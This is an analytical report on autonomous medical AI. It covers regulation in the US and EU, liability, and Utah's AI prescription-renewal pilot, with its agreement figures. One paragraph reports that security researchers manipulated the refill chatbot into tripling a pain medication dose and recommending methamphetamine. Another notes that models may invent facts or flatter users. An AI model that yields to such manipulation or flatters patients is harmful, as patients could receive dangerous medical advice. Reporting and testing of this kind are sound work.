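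Review also protects against having misjudged the AI. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 1% of its right decisions raises the error rate by 0.59 percentage points. If the AI is actually wrong in 10% of cases, the same reviewer cuts the error rate by 3.1 points, to 6.9%. If those are the only two possibilities and all errors are equally serious, review is worth having whenever the chance of the higher rate is above about 16%. This favours reviewing every case when a system is new and reviewing fewer as evidence of its reliability builds up.

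A related danger is correlated failure, in which a faulty update makes one AI repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 20%, a service making 1,000 decisions a day would make about 200 errors on the first day. Someone checking just 50 of those decisions would see about ten errors, and would notice about four of them even if c were only 40%. Correlated failure is therefore a strong reason to have people check some decisions, but a weaker reason to have them approve every one.

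Accountability is harder to measure. Sánchez observes that people can trace an unaided diagnosis to one licensed clinician, whereas the developer, the hospital and the user share responsibility for an AI's output. A named reviewer gives patients someone to question. But if the reviewer has 15 seconds per case and approves nearly everything, the hospital can blame them for errors they had no real chance to prevent.

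Patients may also simply want a doctor. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many patients would probably agree, though they might change their minds if they knew that the AI made fewer errors. For decisions that aren't urgent, a clinic could tell patients the error rate and waiting time for each option and let them choose.

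## How autonomous medical AI is authorised and who answers for it

A hospital that wants an AI to decide some cases alone also needs legal permission. In the United States, this involves both federal and state regulation. The FDA controls the sale of medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The states control who may practise medicine, through boards that license and discipline doctors.

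### Why AI that prescribes falls between the two gates

In the US, the FDA assesses medical software and the states license doctors. This division works well for a narrow tool, such as software that reads retinal photographs, because a licensed doctor still treats the patient. It works less well for a chatbot that takes a history, chooses a drug and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, because the chatbot is a product doing a practitioner's job.

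Doctronic's software renews prescriptions in Utah under a state waiver. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which would put it under state law. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software is a medical device under the FDA's own guidance documents. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel quoted by IT Brief UK, sees a case for both views.

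The FDA evaluates products but does not license practitioners, while medical boards license people but have little experience testing software. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only afterwards. An AI could therefore start prescribing even though neither the FDA nor a medical board has examined it.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI prescribe only if the state authorised it to and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill was still in committee in April 2026. Bressman takes its existence as a sign that the present law is unsettled at best.

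### What a device maker must show

Some software doesn't need FDA authorisation because Congress excluded certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under guidance the FDA updated in January 2026, one test is whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes lighter oversight for tools whose output clinicians can review independently. The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the output, but experiments have repeatedly found that clinicians who could check still accepted wrong advice.

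This exemption doesn't cover software that decides alone. Its maker has to state the intended use, meaning the condition, the patients, the setting and what the output is for. Makers then bring most devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Kim (2026) argues that equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. One reason to agree is that two programs with the same purpose can fail on different patients if they learned from different data.

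A new type of device has no predecessor to match, so the FDA writes requirements that later devices of that type must also meet. It did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, the retinopathy software. The resulting rule requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, but sets no numerical pass mark. The figures must come from tests under the conditions in which clinics will use the product. Makers must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and supply a training programme.

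The label must warn clinics that they should not use the software to look for other diseases and that patients need follow-up care. These warnings protect patients only if somebody at the clinic passes them on.

Software also changes after its maker has tested it. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, setting out the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would justify releasing it. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

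### Which products already decide alone

Very few AI products have permission to diagnose alone. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, and nearly all of them assist a clinician (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). The clearest exceptions check retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. IDx-DR came first, followed by EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

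Medical devices were treating patients without human approval for each treatment before current AI existed. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes. But a doctor chooses the device for the patient and usually sets its limits, so the doctor delegates much less than by letting software choose the drug.

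The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have taken over about 8% of the reporting. It also cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical finding.

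ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, well above the radiologists' own. But ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared, or one in 13, were abnormal, because 72% of these patients had abnormal X-rays. In a clinic where most X-rays are normal, ChestLink would save more work, and a larger share of the X-rays it cleared would be normal.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a clearance number and date, 23 December 2025, for a product called UpDoc. The disagreement may come from different definitions of "generative AI" or "on the market". UpDoc's language model handles the conversation with the patient but does not make clinical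 decisions alone, because a fixed protocol determines what happens next and a clinician supervises.

### The FDA's position at the end of 2026

The FDA has so far published questions about generative AI in medicine but no rules. It issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The agency states on its page for the paper that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

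The FDA suggests grading each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In FDA examples reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. So the FDA has not ruled out autonomous prescribing and is at least considering how it would assess it. Advice can also rank high, for example when software tells a patient how to adjust their insulin, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

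Testing would follow what FDA officials call competency assessment, which they loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The maker would first run the finished product, not just the underlying language model, through a large set of benchmark cases. These might test whether the product recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. This could involve past records, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and some products would not need a prospective study.

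Many clinical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights adds that the comparison might depend on whether the product works alone or with a clinician. It should also depend on what care patients would otherwise get. Software that matches the median doctor is worse for a patient who already has a very good doctor, but much better for one who can't see anyone for two months.

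The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which had lobbied for this and sells related services, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. The argument is persuasive for errors that show up quickly and that a clinic can reverse, but much less so for a missed cancer.

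It is still unclear whether a company can launch a prescribing AI now. Covington points out that the FDA has not said which generative functions are devices, or for which ones it will choose not to enforce the rules that apply (known as enforcement discretion). According to Bressman, the agency had not commented publicly on Utah's programme as of April. A company can't safely treat this silence as permission, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises firms that had assumed they were exempt to reconsider. Some lawyers interviewed for Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

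The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Covington warns that formal policy could still be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of most medical AI, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

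The same article does require case-by-case checks for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally verify each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators set no such rule for medicine, so a product like ChestLink could probably comply if staff monitored it and could switch it off. But being able to reverse an output is of little use when nobody looks at the X-ray.

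Medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act if an outside body has to certify it under device law. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), from the EU's committee of national device regulators, lists every device in class IIa or above as high-risk, including ChestLink. Software in the lowest class is mostly exempt.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year. Until then, existing device law governs medical AI. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

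The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop the change or write the high-risk requirements into device law.

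The duty concerning automation bias may achieve little even when in force. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. The hospital, not the provider, decides how many cases a doctor must review in an hour. Awareness of the bias is also a weak remedy, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

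### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Several researchers want to regulate medical AI more like a doctor than a device. Bressman and colleagues proposed a licence in 2025, and Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed scheme in April 2026. They argue that device rules suit a product with one task, whereas a language model may interpret a blood test, adjust a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation.

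Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, how the 2026 scheme would work, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors.

1. The AI sits all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, and clinicians review a set number of its cases.
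3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but need a clinician to prescribe.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and renewal depends on continued monitoring.

Under Bergman's proposal, a new federal office funded by developers' fees would certify competence, and its decisions would bind the states. CHLPI's earlier *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead* describes a licence for the developer's base model. Bergman's version seems safer, because the same model can behave differently with another company's instructions, records and tools.

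The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would have states license medical AI through a new board. The bill sets out three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and guarantees a final decision within 90 days. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote, so four members of a nine-member board could block it. That threshold is an odd choice for a field in which regulators expect to learn from early mistakes.

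Exams are the weakest part of these schemes. Bressman, who supports licensing, writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at test questions may still invent facts, flatter users or give different answers to the same patient. Passing an exam is better evidence of competence for a human than for a model, partly because the human has also spent years with patients.

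Most of the useful evidence would therefore have to come from supervised practice, and the schemes do not specify how much is enough. By the rule of three, 1,000 reviewed cases without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 0.3%. The reviewers would also need to judge the cases independently.

A licence also assumes there is someone a board can discipline. A doctor who drinks at work or ignores test results risks losing their livelihood, which affects how doctors behave. Software has no livelihood to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the company, which may weigh a fine against its revenue. A board might also hesitate to suspend a widely used AI. Colleagues can take over a suspended doctor's patients, but suspending the AI could leave thousands of people without care on the same day.

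This objection weakens the case for relying on discipline more than the case for licensing as a whole. A regulator can test software on the same 500 cases every month, which doctors would not tolerate, and can withdraw permission for one task while leaving the others in place. Fixed scope, supervised practice and expiry dates don't depend on deterrence. The FDA could adopt most of these measures and still call them device regulation, and its competency proposal already goes some way towards this.

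### Who pays when the AI is wrong

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and have their own duties when choosing and maintaining equipment. A claim against a manufacturer normally requires a defective product or an inadequate warning. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the table shows how these general rules would probably apply.

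| Who answers | When the AI advises | When the AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | For unreasonably following wrong advice or rejecting right advice | For using the AI on an unsuitable patient or ignoring an escalation |
| Hospital | For its clinicians' negligence and for poor training or equipment | For choosing the system, testing it locally and acting on its escalations |
| Developer | For defects and missing warnings, though it can argue that the clinician should have caught the error | For most wrong decisions, if the patient can prove a defect |

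Bressman and colleagues propose writing a similar division into law. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions. Developers would be liable, including for malpractice, where the AI has some autonomy over lower-risk functions. Cases may be hardest for patients when a product has several suppliers. Penn LDI describes products in which one company builds the model, another adapts it and a third supplies add-ons, with no clear accountability among them. In Europe, a revised product liability law explicitly covers software sold after 9 December 2026, which should make claims against developers easier.

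Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of problems patients might have, "we will take the risk". Such a promise covers claims only up to what the company's assets and insurance can pay. The risk is also harder to insure than doctors' scattered mistakes, because one faulty update could produce hundreds of claims at once.

Present rules give a developer two reasons to call its product advisory even if doctors approve nearly everything it recommends: it may avoid FDA review, and it can blame the doctor when something goes wrong. But a doctor named as the supervisor of decisions they never see has good reason to refuse the role or to check every case, because insurance can cover damages but not the loss of a medical licence.

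A clinic may have a financial incentive to delegate too much to AI. Suppose a wrong decision leads to a $200,000 claim once in 100,000 cases, an average of $2 a case. A doctor's review costs $5 a case and prevents half the claims. The clinic then pays $6 a case with review and $2 without it, so it saves $4 by letting the AI decide alone. The same is true if the developer accepts liability and adds the $2 to its price. But if only one in ten equally injured patients sues, the harm is $20 a case, and the $5 review would prevent $10 of it.

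## Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. A 2024 law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company can test a product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Utah planned to reduce physicians' involvement in steps, from approving every renewal to checking a small sample. According to the latest account, from about August, physicians were still approving every renewal.

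### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. It lets the software authorise renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for 192 listed drugs if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. Most of the drugs are common long-term treatments such as statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. A few, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can do serious harm if a patient's health has changed. The software may not issue a first prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

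A request goes through five steps.

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
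4. The software asks about eight things: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies and symptoms.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

The software must also escalate complex cases and those with conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician. According to Medical Economics (2026), patients pay $4 a renewal and can have a free video visit if the software does not clear their request.

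The identity, photograph and pharmacy checks provide good evidence that the patient has the prescription, but the evidence that the drug is still right for them comes mostly from what they tell the software.

### Whether 250 means patients or drug classes

The agreement sets out three phases of physician review.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
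| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first number in the agreement clearly means the first 250 patients overall, but news reports differ on it. Medical Economics describes it as 250 decisions in each drug class, while Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must refill 250 prescriptions in all nine classes before it can leave phase one. The Stanford summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum article, gives 250 patients.

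In practice, Doctronic seems to be following the stricter rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in phase one seven months after launch, though it had very probably handled more than 250 patients by then. The agreement's drug list also has exactly nine classes. Unless the office's director amends the safety protocol in writing, Doctronic would be free to go back to counting patients.

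The stricter rule, which requires 250 renewals in each class, gives much better evidence. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and by the rule of three even a perfect record would rule out only error rates above roughly 10%. With 250 in each class, that limit falls to 1.2%. But nine classes would need 2,250 renewals, and the AI completed fewer than 600 in its first nine months. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. At that pace, the pilot would end before every class had left phase one, even with the full extension.

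Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. In April the state described the same requirement as the agreement and said the review would come soon after the prescription. The agreement sets no deadline for the review, so a physician could find a mistake after the patient had finished a month's supply.

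### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but not what results would be good enough. In phase one, the benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. By contrast, the researchers who tested IDx-DR set their passing thresholds before seeing any results.

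None of the benchmarks measures patients' health, although Doctronic must separately report any adverse outcome it learns of. The approval rate is a particularly poor guide to safety, because it rises whether the software gets better at recognising suitable patients or becomes more lenient. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. Such a change may well be sensible, but cases reviewed before it are weaker evidence of how the software performs afterwards.

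The state's general requirements for healthcare pilots are stricter than those in this contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, calls for companies to list the benchmarks they must meet to move to the next phase and to provide a plan for moving back if results worsen. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for them to disclose the current phase and the dates of any changes.

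### What 97% agreement means

At the launch, a state spokesperson cited Doctronic's finding that its AI matched doctors' prescription recommendations in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The figure probably comes from a study described in Doctronic's proposal, whose authors include the company's two founders. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and found that their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. This was weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

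The pilot's own results are more relevant and less favorable. Fierce Healthcare reports that, in Doctronic's data for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which is the agreement figure Doctronic cites.

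When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians agreed 69% of the time. In the remaining cases, they thought the decision was too cautious. The same data can therefore give several agreement rates.

| Way of counting | Agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one of two physicians approves the renewal | 97% |
| The first physician approves the renewal | 91% |
| The first physician agrees with the AI, counting refusals too | 85% |
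| Two physicians both approve, if the second checks every renewal and queries 9% of those the first approved | 83% |

The last row is hypothetical because the second physician saw only the renewals the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Doctronic's data sheet attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That is probably true of many cases, but it doesn't explain the remaining 3%. If each physician had queried 9% of renewals at random, both would have queried less than 1% of them. Some of the 3% probably had a real problem, unless the second physician was deferring to the first.

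Even if physicians really did agree with the AI in 97% of cases, its error rate would be uncertain. If physicians err in 2% of cases and disagree with the AI in 3%, the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The first physicians' 91% agreement would give a range of 7% to 11%, but that calculation is too harsh because it counts every request for more information as a decision against the renewal.

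The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison. It reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's recommendations are about as defensible as a physician's would be, given the same information, but it is not evidence that the information was sufficient.

### The figures through September

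In October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. In the earlier data, it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so the two figures probably have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the medical questions, for example because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up.

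In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Nonalgorithmic does not give the total number reviewed. If it was 600, the rate would be about 2%. If these 13 are the 3% of renewals that neither physician approved by the company's count, the total would be about 430. Either rate would be high for a service that approved renewals without a physician.

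In phase one, a physician can stop a renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the 13 cases are not 13 injured patients. In phase three, physicians check 5–10% of renewals, so on average they would see only about one of the 13.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress page from about three months into the pilot, lists no serious incidents. According to the page, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risks. This is reassuring about the AI and physicians together, but it does not show what would happen without the physicians. With fewer than 600 renewals, even a perfect record would not rule out serious harm to one patient in 200.

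Doctronic and the state might not learn when a patient is harmed. The company must pass on complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, and patients receive contact details for complaining to the state. But a patient who collapses from internal bleeding will go to a hospital, where staff may see an ordinary prescription for a blood thinner and have no reason to contact Doctronic. The patient may not connect the bleeding with the renewal either. The state could look for such cases by comparing the list of renewals with hospital records.

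Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement data. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new interactions. It warned that patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, though its letter did not cite any case of harm.

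The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

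The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI's renewals would reach patients before a physician had looked at them. But the board compared the AI with a careful reassessment that patients do not always get from a human doctor. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

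Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave a more specific example in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A blood thinner becomes dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, responded that Doctronic had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Both can be right, because the software may escalate many harmless cases and still approve a renewal for a patient who doesn't know they have an ulcer.

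Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent the service from dispensing controlled drugs. Because the pilot also doesn't allow dose changes, the attack is stronger evidence that people can manipulate the underlying chatbot than that they can get dangerous drugs through the refill service.

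### The dispute over health records

The physicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations worked from the information the AI had gathered. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. If an important fact is missing, the AI and the reviewing physician can make the same mistake, which will appear in the data as agreement.

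Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, acknowledges that the pharmacy record leaves out blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent appointments. A patient taking metformin for diabetes whose kidneys are failing can have the same pharmacy record as one whose kidneys are healthy. Under the agreement, the software asks patients whether they have completed their monitoring tests, but they may not know the results.

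The office considered three policies. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a free telehealth appointment. It could require the company only to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declined. Or it could change nothing. It chose to require a recommendation, mainly because the stricter rule might exclude the estimated 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor.

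The memorandum also argues that other renewals are often based on no more information than the AI has. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue after a limited look at the patient's recent history, and telehealth companies refill prescriptions for people they have never treated. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. In Utah, such a refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

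This is the state's best argument, because patients will often compare Doctronic with a hurried approval or no medicine. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, and that records matter most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles.

Two of the reasons for rejecting a strict rule are weaker. The first is that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and the same memorandum calls for blood tests before some patients can continue other listed drugs. The second is that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, but physicians will stop doing so after that phase, when the missing information matters most. A strict rule would also exclude fewer people than the 22% figure suggests, because those without a regular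 doctor could take the free appointment.

A direct test would give a separate group of physicians the full health records for a random sample of renewals. The share of decisions they changed would show how much the AI and its reviewers had missed.

The office did propose stricter rules for riskier drugs. It wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, removed from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners and related drugs, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and painkillers such as ibuprofen, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would get 30 days' supply at first and see a physician at about 90 days. The slides for the medical board confirm that the state has removed one drug and tightened the requirements for health records, but they do not name the drug.

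The argument for accepting some risk is that people are harmed when they go without their medicine. The memorandum cites estimates that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Neither figure measures how many missed doses the pilot has prevented, because many users might have got the same renewal from their own doctor a few days later. The state acknowledges on its progress page that there is no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotal reports of round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

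### Who is answerable

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the doctor's licensing board or claim against the doctor's insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

Under the agreement, the state promises not to enforce certain licensing and professional-conduct rules against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The state has therefore largely agreed not to discipline the doctor named on the prescription for relying on the AI. The agreement also exempts the software from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need that record to prove what the software asked.

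Patients keep the right to sue Doctronic. But according to the state's memorandum, the company's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. These terms are hard to reconcile with Oskowitz's promise that the company would take the risk.

The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap on damages to renewals. The slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements, but Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in late August, still described a cap on damages and mandatory individual arbitration for patients. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not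 worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to decide.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an analysis whose co-authors include the law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. It notes that the system is due to begin deciding without direct human oversight after only 250 cases. The JAMA Health Forum article stresses that the waiver of professional-conduct rules depends on Doctronic keeping to its contract. The contract is therefore the main protection for patients, so its lack of pass marks and its loose timetable for later review matter more than they would in an ordinary trial.

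### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to much broader use. Utah had already approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that in October the state launched new pilots in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

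The acne pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) reports that the company, Nolla Health, will introduce the service in three stages. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) adds that doctors must review every case. If the pilot follows Doctronic's pattern, this requirement may apply only to the first stage.

An AI has to do more to write a first prescription than to renew one. When Doctronic's software renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken it for some time. An AI that treats acne has to recognise the condition, rule out others that look similar and choose a drug the patient may never have taken. Starting with acne is fairly cautious because the condition is visible and many of its treatments are mild. But isotretinoin, a drug for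 severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so the safety of such a service depends heavily on which drugs it is allowed to prescribe.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's two largest health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme. It also lists a pilot by the company August AI. The health systems' involvement could help with the problem of missing records if it gives the pilots access to patients' laboratory results and hospital visits. The state has also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 further proposals.

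## Monitoring the system, retesting new versions and withdrawing autonomy

An AI that passed its tests can become less reliable after a hospital lets it act alone, so someone has to keep measuring its errors and have the power to stop it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

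### Which signals warn early

A system's reliability can fall even if nobody changes the software. Patients or equipment may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner (covariate shift). A disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons (label shift). The correct answer for the same findings may also change, for example after a new treatment guideline (concept drift). A hospital that monitors only the system's inputs will miss the effect of a new guideline, because the incoming patients look the same as before.

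| What to track | When a problem usually shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix and missing data | Days | Patients can change without any loss of accuracy, and the reverse |
| Escalations | Days | The rate also rises when patients are harder or an update is more cautious |
| Overrides | Days to weeks | A fall may mean that staff have stopped checking |
| Errors in audited samples | Weeks to months | Small samples miss rare errors |
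| Complaints and incident reports | Weeks to months | People report only some of the errors they notice |
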